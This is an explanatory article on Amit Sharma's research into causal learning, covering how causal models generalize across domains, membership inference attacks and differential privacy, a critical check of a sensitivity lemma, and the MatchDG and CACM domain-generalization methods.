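# Amit Sharma's research on causal learning, generalization and privacy

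## Sharma's two claims and the ideas behind them

Amit Sharma is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research India who works on causal inference, which tries to separate causes from correlations in data. He earned his doctorate at Cornell University and was a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft's New York laboratory from 2015 to 2017. On his Microsoft page, he says he treats algorithms as interventions, much like a medical treatment whose effect can be measured. He found that recommendation engines such as Amazon's account for less than 10% of traffic, although people commonly credit them with 30% to 80% of online activity. The Stack's *Unusual bedfellows* names him and Emre Kiciman as the original creators of DoWhy, an open-source library for causal analysis. His recent work concerns the reasoning of language models. *interwhen* (Bhat, Chanda and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, presents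 a way to check a model's output against a set of verifiers while the model is still working. Sharma gave his title as Principal Researcher when he presented that system with a Microsoft colleague in a May 2026 talk (Lara and Sharma, *Introducing Interwhen*).

This older work rests on two claims. The generalization claim is that a model that predicts an outcome from its causes performs better on unfamiliar data than one that uses every input that helps it predict. The privacy claim is that such a model also reveals less about whose records were in its training data. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (Tople, Sharma and Nori, 2020) made both claims and derived the second from the first. In 2021, Sharma, Shruti Tople and Divyat Mahajan developed a training method based on the generalization claim and, in a separate study, narrowed the privacy claim.

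### Causes, symptoms and scanner marks

Suppose hospital A builds a model to predict which patients have pneumonia, then shares it with hospital B. Each record at A holds the patient's exposure to an infectious agent, their temperature on arrival, and a mark that the X-ray scanner prints on its images. Exposure helps cause the disease, and fever is a consequence of it. The portable scanner's mark appears more often on images from people with pneumonia only because A uses that scanner for its sickest patients. All three inputs lower the model's error at A, and ordinary neural network training doesn't favor any one of them over the others.

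Exposure is a causal feature, meaning an input that directly causes the outcome. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effect, so the causal features are the "parents" of the outcome. The scanner mark is a spurious feature because it is correlated with the outcome in the training data but may not be elsewhere. A stable feature has the same relation to the outcome in every domain, where a domain is one source or condition of data, such as one hospital. Tople and colleagues use "causal model" for a predictor that uses only the causal features and "associational model" for one that may use any feature.

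Every bed at hospital B has a portable scanner, so the mark carries no information. B's nurses hand out paracetamol before they take anyone's temperature, so fever no longer predicts the disease. B's patients may have had more exposure on average, but a given exposure still leads to pneumonia as often as at A, because neither the scanners nor the paracetamol affects how an infection takes hold.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) state this generally in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Given all the direct causes of an outcome, the distribution of that outcome does not change when someone interferes with other variables in the system. They trace the idea to work on "autonomy" in economics, going back to Haavelmo in 1944, and use it to infer causes from sets of variables whose relation to the outcome stays the same across experimental settings. Tople and colleagues instead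 start with causes that are already known or learned by some other method, and expect predictions based on them to be stable.

The principle holds only under certain conditions, and much of the later argument depends on them. The model must include every direct cause. If immune status also matters and the model leaves it out, the apparent effect of exposure will differ between a hospital with young patients and one with old patients. An indirect cause can't replace a direct one. Crowded housing may predict pneumonia at A because it raises exposure, but stop predicting it in a town where people wear masks. Finally, no one can interfere with the outcome itself, as B's doctors would if they diagnosed pneumonia by a looser standard. Tople and colleagues write that causal relationships are invariant "by definition", but their theorems assume this invariance and also assume that the data include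 every causal feature.

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, consider a cause X₁, an outcome Y that equals X₁ plus random noise, and an effect X₂ that equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The cause and the noise in the outcome both have variance σ², which differs between domains. In the hospital's terms, X₁ is exposure, Y is the severity of the disease and X₂ is a symptom score. Fitting a least-squares regression in each of two hospitals, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20, gives these coefficients:

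| Inputs used | Hospital with σ² = 10 | Hospital with σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure only | 1 | 1 |
| Symptom only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | exposure 0.091, symptom 0.909 | exposure 0.048, symptom 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause comes out the same in both hospitals, but it predicts much less accurately than the regression on both inputs when conditions stay the same. In the hospital with σ² = 10, its mean squared error is 10, against about 0.9 for the regression on both inputs, because the symptom closely tracks the disease. If another, otherwise identical hospital holds the symptom at zero with a drug, the error of the regression on exposure stays at 10, while that of the regression on both inputs rises to about 18. The latter error would have no upper limit if the intervention could push the symptom score to any extreme value. The generalization claim is therefore about safety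 under change and does not promise the best accuracy on familiar data. A user who is sure that nothing will change has good reason to keep the symptom as an input.

Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the data from all training domains and minimizes the average loss, so the model learns to use the symptom as readily as the exposure. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, keeps the domains separate and looks for a representation of the inputs on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. IRM doesn't need a causal graph, which matters for images because nobody can specify the causal relations between pixels.

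Hospitals A and B have real counterparts. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital, and tested them on images from the Indiana University network. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The model trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from those two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

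Much of the network's high score on images from its training hospitals appears to have come from recognizing the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. A separate network identified the source of an image almost without error, getting 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images right, partly by using the labels that mark left and right on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in the rate of pneumonia at each site. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on those from the training hospitals. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score on images from the training hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

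The Indiana data contained only 39 images with pneumonia, so the score there is uncertain (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885). Networks trained on data from a single institution did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that institution. The study is good evidence that spurious features can inflate a score, but it did not test whether a causal model would have done better.

The definition is also awkward to apply to medical images. A shadow on the lung is an effect of pneumonia, so a strict causal model of the disease could not use it. Tople and colleagues concede in a footnote that predicting a disease may require its symptoms, but warn that such a model assumes that nobody will ever intervene on the symptoms and that the data include all the symptoms' other causes. Whether a feature counts as causal can depend on whether the model predicts the illness or the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues,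 for example, took their labels from radiologists' written reports, and the look of the lung does cause what a radiologist writes.

### Membership inference

A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The harm is clearest when being in the data reveals something private. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who can tell that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

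Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define the attack as a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker can query the model and has to say which it is. Attack accuracy is the share of correct answers. Membership advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. An attacker who flags 70% of members and 40% of non-members has an advantage of 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. With equal numbers in the two groups, the accuracy is the average of the 70% of members and 60% of non-members classified correctly, which is 65%. The two scores carry the same information, since advantage equals twice the accuracy minus one. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and an advantage of 0, while a perfect attack gives an accuracy of 100% and an advantage of 1.

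Overfitting helps the attacker because an overfitted model makes smaller errors on its training records than on new ones. Yeom and colleagues analyze a simple attack that relies only on this difference. The attacker looks up the model's loss on the record and answers "non-member" with a probability proportional to that loss. They prove that the attack's advantage equals the generalization gap (the average loss on new data minus the average loss on training data) divided by the largest possible loss. If hospital A's model diagnoses 95% of its training patients correctly and 80% of new ones, the attacker can call every correctly diagnosed patient a member and gain an advantage of 0.15, or an accuracy of 57.5%.

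So overfitting is sufficient for leakage, but Yeom and colleagues also prove that it is not necessary. They construct a training procedure that adds an artificial record, derived from a secret key, for each real one. An attacker who holds the key can query the model on the artificial records and identify almost perfectly who was in the training set, although the model generalizes nearly as well as one trained without them. They trained image classifiers this way and recovered membership with little loss in the classifiers' accuracy. That case involves a malicious programmer, but it shows that a small generalization gap does not prove that a model keeps its training data private.

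Tople and colleagues changed the attack game by letting the non-members come from a different distribution, on the ground that hospitals do share models with other hospitals. A model that relies on A's scanner mark will make large errors on B's patients, and the attacker can use those errors to sort A's training patients from B's. This broadens the threat model but makes the attacker's score harder to interpret. Yeom and colleagues drew both groups from one population so that access to the model would be the attacker's only source of advantage. Once the groups differ in hospital as well as in membership, an attacker can score well by detecting the hospital, without being able to tell A's training patients from A's other patients.

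### Differential privacy and the cost of noise

Attack scores describe particular attacks, and a cleverer attacker may do better. Differential privacy offers a guarantee against all of them. A randomized training procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Replacing one patient's record can then change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. That factor is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 at ε = 1, so a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. Yeom and colleagues show that the membership advantage against such a procedure cannot exceed e^ε − 1, which is about 0.11 at ε = 0.1. When ε is above about 0.69, this bound exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage, so it no longer limits the advantage.

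The usual way to achieve the guarantee is to add noise, and the amount depends on sensitivity: the most that the learned parameters can change, summed over all of them, when someone replaces one training record. The Laplace mechanism adds to each parameter a random number from the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell-like curve centred on zero, with

noise scale = sensitivity / ε.

If replacing one patient can move a model's single coefficient by at most 0.02 and the hospital wants ε = 0.5, it needs noise of scale 0.04, which shifts the coefficient by 0.04 on average, up or down. With the same noise, a model with half that sensitivity, 0.01, would get ε = 0.25. Lowering the sensitivity therefore gives a stronger privacy guarantee without adding noise. But sensitivity is a maximum over all pairs of neighbouring datasets, so establishing it requires a proof about the training procedure,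 and good accuracy at hospital B is not enough.

Overfitting connects the two claims. If it helps an attacker, features that keep a model from overfitting to one hospital's distribution might reduce the attacker's advantage. Tople and colleagues also argued that a model confined to such features is no more sensitive to the replacement of a single patient than an associational model, so the same amount of noise would give it an equal or smaller ε.

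## The privacy theorems and their first tests, 2019 to 2020

Tople and colleagues circulated their paper in 2019 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2020.

### A bound on error in a new domain

Theorem 1 concerns a model that learns from data with distribution P, such as hospital A's patients, and then makes predictions on data with distribution P*, such as hospital B's. It has four main assumptions:

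- The data include every causal feature, or parent, of the outcome Y. Together these features form X_C.
- P(Y|X_C), the distribution of the outcome given its parents, is the same in P and P*. The distribution of the inputs may change in any other way.
- The distributions overlap, so that any kind of patient who turns up at B could also have turned up at A.
- The model classes are nested. The causal models include the best possible predictor from X_C, and every causal model also belongs to the larger class of associational models.

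An early version of the theorem used the outcome's Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents in the graph. Once a model has these variables, no others improve its predictions on familiar data. The published version uses only the parents, because an intervention on a child variable, such as hospital B's paracetamol, would mislead a model that relied on that variable.

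The theorem bounds the loss on P* minus the training loss. To get there, Tople and colleagues add and subtract the model's loss on new data from P. They then use the triangle inequality to compare the model with h_P, the best model in its class for P. This gives

loss on P* − training loss ≤ generalization gap on P + discrepancy + loss of h_P on P* + loss of h_P on P.

The discrepancy measures how far apart P and P* are for a given class of models. Any two models in the class disagree by some average amount under P and by some average amount under P*. The discrepancy is the largest difference between these two averages across all pairs of models in the class.

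Much of this follows from using a smaller class of models, whether or not the restriction is causal. A smaller class cannot have a larger discrepancy or a larger standard bound on its generalization gap. Causality matters for the loss of h_P on P*. Since P(Y|X_C) stays the same, the best causal model for hospital A is also the best causal model for hospital B. The best associational model for A may use the scanner mark and fail at B.

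If the causes determine the outcome exactly, the best causal model makes no errors at either hospital, and the bound for causal models is no larger than the bound for associational models, whatever P* is. If the outcome is partly random, an associational model can have the lower loss at A, and may also have the lower loss at B if little has changed. For this case, Tople and colleagues prove only that the largest bound over all possible P* is no larger for causal models than for associational ones.

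Both results compare upper bounds, and the model with the lower bound can still have the higher error. For example, the causal model could have a bound of 0.2 and an actual error of 0.15, while the associational model has a bound of 0.4 and an actual error of 0.05. In its conditions, the paper also wrongly lists squared error among the losses that obey the triangle inequality. The squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, but the squared errors between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2. Absolute error does obey the inequality.

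### From error to privacy

Theorem 2 applies the same idea to single records. If one record comes from the training data and another from outside it, and both outcomes follow P(Y|X_C), the largest possible difference between a model's losses on the two is no greater for a causal model than for an associational one. In the proof, Tople and colleagues hold the outside patient's exposure fixed and choose the scanner mark that pushes the associational model furthest from the truth. They must also assume that the associational class is "suitably complex", because a lower average training loss does not guarantee that the lowest loss on any single record is lower.

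From there they argue in Lemma 1 that a causal model has sensitivity no greater than an associational model's. It then follows from the Laplace mechanism that, with equal noise, ε is no larger for the causal model (Theorem 3). Suppose replacing one patient can change the causal model by at most 0.05 and the associational model by at most 0.1. With noise of scale 0.1 on both, the causal model has ε = 0.5 and the associational model has ε = 1.

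Theorem 4 gives another way to get a smaller ε. A hospital, for example, could split its data among many "teacher" models, let them vote on each new case and add noise to the vote counts. One patient's record can change only one teacher's vote, so it matters less when the winning answer has a large lead. Tople and colleagues argue that causal teachers agree more in the worst case, which gives a smaller ε at equal accuracy. They find no difference between causal and non-causal teachers when the noise exceeds the winning margin.

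The causal model's smaller ε also limits attacks more tightly. Theorem 5 of Tople and colleagues bounds membership advantage by e^ε − 1, which is 0.65 for the causal model in the example and 1.72 for the associational one. Advantage cannot exceed 1, so the second figure sets no limit. Theorem 6 compares the largest advantage any attacker can reach against each model. The best attacker checks whether the noisy model is closer to the model fitted with the patient's record or to the one fitted with a replacement record. For a single coefficient, this attack has an advantage of 1 − e^(−ε/2), or 0.22 against the causal model and 0.39 against the associational one.

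The proofs of both theorems use a step from Yeom and colleagues, who swap a member for a non-member from the same population. The step does not work for non-members from another hospital, because an attacker may recognize them from their records alone.

In Corollary 2, Tople and colleagues conclude that with unlimited data the attacker's advantage against a causal model falls to zero, because the model converges to the same predictor whether it learns from P or from P*. But an associational model also converges to one predictor as its data from P grow, so its output stops depending on which of hospital A's patients were in the training set. The corollary therefore distinguishes the two kinds of model only when the non-members come from a distribution other than P.

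Theorem 7 concerns attribute inference, in which an attacker uses the model to guess a missing feature of someone's record. It states that a causal model cannot reveal non-causal features because it never uses them. The same is true of any feature that a model leaves out. But Tople and colleagues note that an attacker may still recover a feature the model does use by trying its possible values.

### A check of the sensitivity proof

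Theorems 3, 5 and 6 all depend on Lemma 1, so its proof deserves a closer look. What follows is an original check of the proof in the paper's supplement, not a published critique. Write Δ_c and Δ_a for the sensitivities of the causal and associational models, and n for the number of training records. The lemma assumes a loss that is λ-strongly convex (it curves upward around its minimum at a rate of at least λ) and ρ-Lipschitz (it changes by at most ρ per unit of change in the parameters). Tople and colleagues derive

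Δ_c² ≤ (8ρ / λn) · Δ_a

and conclude that Δ_c ≤ Δ_a once n is large enough. Neither the derivation nor the conclusion holds.

The derivation fails where they compare one model's loss on two neighbouring datasets, S and S′. They infer that the model fitted to S′ has at least as much loss on S as on S′, because it minimizes loss on S′. But minimizing loss on S′ only means that no other model has lower loss on S′. The same model could have even lower loss on S if S is easier to fit.

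Fitting a mean shows this. Suppose S contains 100 zeros and S′ contains 99 zeros and a single 1. The number that minimizes squared error on S′ is its mean, 0.01. The average loss of this fit is 0.0099 on S′ and 0.0001 on S, the reverse of what the proof needs.

The example also violates the inequality that Tople and colleagues derive from this step. With outcomes between 0 and 1, ρ is 2. The loss of the model fitted to S is 0.01 higher on S′ than on S, and no other pair of datasets gives a larger difference. By the proof, this difference should be at most (4ρ/n) times the distance between the two fits, or 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.0008. Adding 1 to every loss makes squared error satisfy the triangle inequality on this range without changing the differences, so the example meets the lemma's conditions on the loss.

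The conclusion would fail even if the derivation were sound. To get from Δ_c² ≤ (8ρ/λn)·Δ_a to Δ_c ≤ Δ_a, Tople and colleagues need Δ_c to be at least 8ρ/(λn). They require a sample large enough to ensure this, treating Δ_c as fixed while n grows. But two earlier steps of their proof together give Δ_c ≤ 4ρ/(λn), so Δ_c is at most half the required value at every sample size. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues prove the same limit in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015), the source of one of those steps. In the example of the mean, where λ is also 2, the sensitivity is 0.01 and the limit is 0.04, but the last step requires a sensitivity of at least 0.08.

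The lemma is therefore unproved, though it may still be true. For linear models with a penalty on the squared weights, a simpler argument proves the inequality. It starts with the two neighbouring datasets whose causal models differ most, and sets each extra feature to zero in every record. The penalty keeps the weights on those features at zero, so the two associational models differ by exactly as much as the causal ones. The associational model's sensitivity is the largest such difference over all pairs of neighbouring datasets, so it cannot be smaller than the causal model's.

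That argument, however, does not depend on the features being causal. If the maximum runs over all possible datasets, the argument holds for any set of features and any subset of it. For example, a model that uses only the scanner mark is no more sensitive than one that uses the mark, fever and exposure together. Under the rescued lemma, then, a causal model benefits only because it uses fewer inputs.

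Even then, there may be no advantage in sensitivity. The limit of 4ρ/(λn) does not include the number of features, and extra features need not raise ρ if the hospital scales each patient's inputs to a total length of at most 1. A short list does reduce the total noise. Wu and colleagues use a noise vector with one component per feature. With 95% probability, its length is below d·ln(d/0.05) times the sensitivity divided by ε, where d is the number of features. The factor d·ln(d/0.05) is about 7 for two features and about 120 for twenty. A hospital could therefore get more accurate predictions at the same ε by dropping inputs, provided the ones it keeps predict well.

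The lemma also covers fewer cases than ordinary differential privacy. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, write that the definition "requires robustness against all data sets", so they make no assumptions about the data when they prove privacy. Tople and colleagues consider only neighbouring datasets whose outcomes follow P(Y|X_C). This restriction excludes nothing if every outcome is possible for every patient, but if the causes fix the outcome exactly, it excludes any record with a wrongly entered diagnosis. Such a record could change the model more than any permitted record could, and the guarantee given by the calculated ε would not cover that patient.

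### Attacks on networks with known causes

The experiments measured attacks on models without added noise, so they provide direct evidence about the privacy claim but do not test Theorem 3. Tople and colleagues used four published Bayesian networks (Child, Alarm, Sachs and Water), each with between 11 and 37 variables. A Bayesian network is a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents. The outcome was an X-ray report in Child, blood pressure in Alarm, and the level of a protein called Akt in Sachs.

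The researchers drew between 1,000 and 1 million records from each network and trained on 60% of them. The causal model estimated the outcome's probability table from its parents alone. The associational model, a neural network with three hidden layers, used every variable except the outcome as input. One test set came from the same distribution as the training data. For the other, the researchers replaced the probabilities of the inputs with random ones but kept the outcome's probability table. The attacker was a small neural network trained on records labeled as members or non-members of the training data. It learned to tell them apart by the model's confidence scores.

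On data from the same distribution, attacks on the neural network for Child were more than 60% accurate with small samples and fell to 50%, or chance, after about 10,000 records. This pattern is typical of overfitting. On the shifted data, attack accuracy against the neural network grew with the sample and reached about 80% at 50,000 records, while accuracy against the causal model stayed below 60% and fell to chance above 100,000 records. Results were similar on the other three datasets. When the researchers increased the shift in the inputs gradually, attacks on the neural network became much more accurate after even a small change, while attacks on the causal model stayed near 50%.

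Because the graphs were known, the researchers could give the causal model the true parents of Y, generate as much data as they wanted and change the inputs while holding P(Y|X_C) exactly constant. The design therefore builds in the assumptions of Theorem 1. It cannot test whether anyone could find the right parents in hospital records, or what happens when a cause is missing from the data. Tople and colleagues leave unknown causal features, missing causes and selection bias to future work.

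One result fits poorly with the argument that generalization protects privacy. With more than about 10,000 records from Child, both models lost the same amount of accuracy between the training data and the shifted data, yet only the neural network became easier to attack. The attacker must have used information in the confidence scores that accuracy does not measure.

The number of inputs is one possible explanation. The causal model returns one set of scores for each combination of parent values, so an outcome with few parents yields few distinct outputs. The neural network's scores can vary with every variable in the graph, including all those whose distribution the researchers had changed. The paper does not report results for a neural network restricted to the parents, or for a probability table built on an equally small set of non-causal features. Either would have helped to separate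 the effect of causality from that of model type and size.

Tople and colleagues did test what happens when the causal structure is wrong. A simple search algorithm found the true parents in Child, Alarm and Sachs, so they put in errors by hand, adding non-causal features to the outcome's parents. For Sachs the results were:

| Model | Attack accuracy (%) | Prediction accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
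| Two true parents | 50 | 79 |
| Two true parents and one false | 52 | 75 |
| Two true parents and two false | 61 | 68.8 |
| Neural network | 76 | 73 |

Including one false parent reduced the model's privacy slightly, and including two reduced it a good deal more. The model with two false parents predicted less accurately than the neural network but was still harder to attack, so here too the two kinds of accuracy did not move together. Each false parent also gave the model another input, so the table cannot show whether the harm came from using non-causal features or just from using more features.

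### Coloured digits

For images, Tople and colleagues used coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Arjovsky and colleagues had designed to test IRM. The task is to tell low digits from high ones. Shape causes the label, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a perfect shape classifier would be right 75% of the time. Colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Tople and colleagues used IRM, which needs no causal graph, to represent the causal model and ERM to represent the associational one, although later tests found that IRM may miss stable features.

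The ERM model was 87% accurate on training images and 16% on test images, so it had mostly learned colour. The IRM model was 70% accurate on training images and 69% on test images. The attack was 66% accurate against the ERM model and 53% against the IRM model.

The ERM model was more exposed than the 66% figure suggests. An attacker who knows the true labels can call every correctly classified image a member. Against ERM, this rule would correctly identify 87% of the members and 84% of the non-members, for an overall accuracy of 85.5% if the groups are the same size. Against IRM, its accuracy would be 50.5%. But the non-members in this test are images with the colours reversed, so the rule would work about as well against an ERM model trained on other images with the original colours.

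## Causal matching for unseen domains, 2020 to the present

In the privacy experiments, a known graph supplied the causal features. Images come with no such graph, so in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021) looked for a way to make a network rely on causal features without specifying them in advance. They studied domain generalization, in which a model trains on several domains and then makes predictions in one absent from its training data.

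### The trouble with matching whole classes

Many earlier methods train a network so that, within each class, its internal representation of an input, Φ(x), has the same distribution in every domain. For example, the representations of pneumonia patients should have the same distribution at hospital A as at hospital B. But if A's patients are mostly old and B's mostly young, their lungs differ, and forcing the two distributions to be the same can distort the features the network should learn.

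Mahajan and colleagues show this with two inputs, x₁ = x_c + α and x₂ = α. The hidden causal feature x_c decides the label, which is positive when x_c is at least 0. The offset α depends only on the domain, like a scanner's brightness setting. Within each class, values are spread evenly over these ranges:

| Domain | α | x_c, positive | x_c, negative | x₁, positive | x₁, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
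| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

Within each class, x₁ has the same distribution in both training domains, so a representation made of x₁ alone meets the condition. A cut-off at 1.5 classifies all the training data correctly. On the test domain it gets every negative case right but only a quarter of the positive ones, for an accuracy of 62.5%. Moving the cut-off within the gap between the training classes can raise that to 75% at most. The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers x_c and is 100% accurate in all three domains, but it violates the condition because its values for positive cases cover different ranges in the two training domains. They prove that the condition is safe when the causal features have the same distribution within each class across all domains (Proposition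 1).

They also trained networks on synthetic "slab" data with two inputs. One separates the classes with a single cut-off, but it is uninformative for 10% of records in one training domain and for all records in the test domain. The other is divided into seven bands, or slabs, with alternating labels. It is harder to learn but equally reliable in every domain. ERM scored 57.6% on the test domain, and the best class-conditional method scored 64.7%. "Perfect matching", which pulls together the representations of inputs from the same slab, scored 77.8%.

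That comparison favours perfect matching because the method was given the slab number of every training input, and the slab is the causal feature here. The slabs also had similar distributions in both training domains, so Proposition 1 can't explain why the class-conditional methods failed. Mahajan and colleagues conjecture that a network learns the simpler input first and keeps using it because that input also satisfies the condition.

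### Objects in place of causes

Their alternative starts from a causal model of how images arise. An object is the thing pictured, such as one patient or one handwritten digit. It determines the causal features X_C, which a person looks at to assign the label Y. The object and the domain together determine other features, X_A, such as position or brightness. X_C and X_A produce the image. The patient's true condition is a separate variable that comes before the object, so a shadow on the lung can count as a causal feature.

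Even unlimited data from many domains, with every object identified, cannot uniquely determine the causal features X_C (Proposition 2), because the label and the image depend on X_C through functions that are also unknown. Doubling every value of X_C and halving it again inside both functions changes nothing observable. Neither does adding to X_C a property of the object that both functions ignore.

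So Mahajan and colleagues use a property that X_C must have: for a given object, it is the same in every domain. A digit keeps its shape when someone rotates it. Inputs from one object should therefore share a representation. A network could achieve that by giving all images the same representation, so the training loss (equation 3) also rewards correct classification:

loss = Σ_d L_d(h(Φ(x)), y) + λ · Σ dist(Φ(x_j), Φ(x_k)).

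L_d is the classification loss in domain d, and h turns a representation into a prediction. The last sum is over pairs of inputs from the same object in different domains, and λ is the weight of this penalty. In the counterexample, an object with x_c = 1.5 has x₁ = 2.5 in one training domain and 3.5 in the other. The distance between the object's two representations is therefore 1 if the representation is x₁ and 0 if it is x₁ − x₂.

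With unlimited data and a suitable λ, minimizing this loss yields the true function, provided that the object and the domain don't completely determine the domain-dependent features (Theorem 1). With limited data it may not, because the penalty removes only features that change between versions of the same object. If most pneumonia patients in the training data are men, the network can still use sex as a clue, since a patient's sex is the same in every version of their image.

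### How MatchDG finds its pairs

Most datasets don't record which inputs share an object, so the MatchDG algorithm has to estimate which ones do. It assumes that two inputs from the same class have closer causal features than two inputs from different classes. The counterexample violates this assumption, as noted in the paper's supplement, although a version with the classes further apart satisfies it.

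Phase I starts by pairing each input with random inputs of the same class from other domains. It then trains a network with a contrastive loss, which for input j and its match k is

−log[ e^(sim(j,k)/τ) / (e^(sim(j,k)/τ) + Σ_i e^(sim(j,i)/τ)) ].

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two representations, i runs over inputs from other classes in the same batch, and τ is a tuning constant. The loss falls as matched inputs move closer together and inputs from other classes move apart from them. At regular intervals, the algorithm re-pairs each input with its nearest same-class neighbours from other domains. A slanted 7 first paired with an upright 7 may later be paired with its own rotated copy.

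Phase II trains a classifier with equation 3, using the pairs from the final representation. Earlier methods searched for matches and learned to classify at the same time. Separating the two steps recovered more of the true pairs in the paper's tests.

A variant, MDGHybrid, adds a penalty for pairs of images known to show the same object because the researchers made one from the other, for example by flipping it or changing its colours.

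### What matching gained

Rotated MNIST shows the same handwritten digits at seven angles from 0° to 90°, so the true pairs are known. Mahajan and colleagues tested on 0° and 90° and varied the training angles. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs:

| Training angles | ERM | Random same-class pairs | MatchDG | True pairs (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 93.0 | 93.4 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
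| 30°, 45°, 60° | 76.2 | 78.3 | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| 30°, 45° | 59.7 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 80.4 |

MatchDG helped most when there were few training angles. With two angles, it closed about half the gap between ERM and the oracle, while IRM scored 59.5%, no better than ERM. One likely reason is that IRM's penalty depends on the training loss and can vanish once a network fits its training data perfectly. Even then, two images of the same digit can have different representations, so the matching penalty continues to affect training.

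Three metrics measure how well Phase I recovered the true pairs. Overlap is the share of Phase I's matches that are correct. Top-10 overlap is the share of inputs whose true partner is among the ten nearest candidates. Mean rank is the average position of the true partner when candidates are sorted from nearest to farthest, so a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset and method | Overlap (%) | Top-10 overlap (%) | Mean rank |
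|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ERM | 15.8 | 48.8 | 27.4 |
| MNIST, MatchDG | 28.9 | 64.2 | 18.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ERM | 2.1 | 11.1 | 224.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MatchDG | 17.9 | 43.1 | 89.0 |

The paper's abstract gives a top-10 overlap of "over 50%" on both datasets. The overlap was above 50% on MNIST, where ordinary training already reached 48.8%, but it was 43.1% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The improvement over ordinary training was larger on Fashion-MNIST, but most true partners there remained outside the top ten.

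Gains were smaller on real images. PACS contains 9,991 images of seven kinds of objects in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each style in turn serves as the test domain. With a ResNet-50 network, average accuracy was 85.7% for ERM, 86.1% for MatchDG and 87.5% for the hybrid. RSC, a competing method that suppresses the features a network relies on most, reached 87.8%. The hybrid's advantage over ERM came mainly from cartoons and sketches, while on paintings it did slightly worse than ERM.

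The chest X-rays came from the RSNA, CheXpert and NIH collections. The researchers shifted every healthy image downwards in the training domains but not in the test domain, which made position a spurious feature. With RSNA as the test domain, ERM scored about 80% on its training domains but only 55.1% on RSNA, where the hybrid scored 64.3%. Training on RSNA itself gave 73.8%, so the hybrid closed about half the gap between ERM and that result. On CheXpert, the hybrid scored 60.6%, ERM 60.9% and IRM 63.3%. MatchDG without augmentations did slightly worse than ERM on both CheXpert and NIH. Knowing some of the true pairs appears to have mattered more than the algorithm used to guess them.

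The ERM figure for PACS came from DomainBed, a testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in their 2020 paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They ran nine algorithms on seven datasets under the same tuning rules and found that carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the state of the art. Since then, researchers who claim that a method generalizes better have had to beat a much stronger baseline.

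### No single condition suits every shift

Sharma's next paper on the subject, *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022), explains some of these uneven results. It distinguishes four ways a spurious attribute can relate to the label. The attribute may be independent of the label, as rotation is; the label may cause it; the two may share a hidden cause; or data collection may have linked them.

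Each relation requires a different constraint on the representation. If pneumonia leaves a mark on the record, patients with more exposure have more marks overall, but among patients with pneumonia the mark is unrelated to exposure. The representation should therefore be independent of the mark within each class.

Now suppose that weak immunity, which the data don't include, causes both pneumonia and the mark. The mark is unrelated to exposure across all patients but related to it among those with pneumonia, because a patient with weak immunity needs less exposure to fall ill. Requiring independence within each class would therefore penalize a representation for capturing exposure, which it should contain.

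Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence constraint is valid for all four relations, so any algorithm with a fixed constraint must fail on some dataset (Theorem 3.1). The causal graph in the matching paper covers only the case where the domain is an independent attribute. In Kaur and colleagues' algorithm, CACM, the user specifies each attribute's type and the algorithm applies the corresponding constraint. On coloured digits, CACM reached 70.4% accuracy, against 50.0% for IRM and a ceiling of 75%. When colour and rotation both shifted, it reached 54.1%, and no other method exceeded 50%, the level of guessing. On photographs of toys under changed lighting, the correct constraint gave 85.4% and the best incorrect one gave 79.7%.

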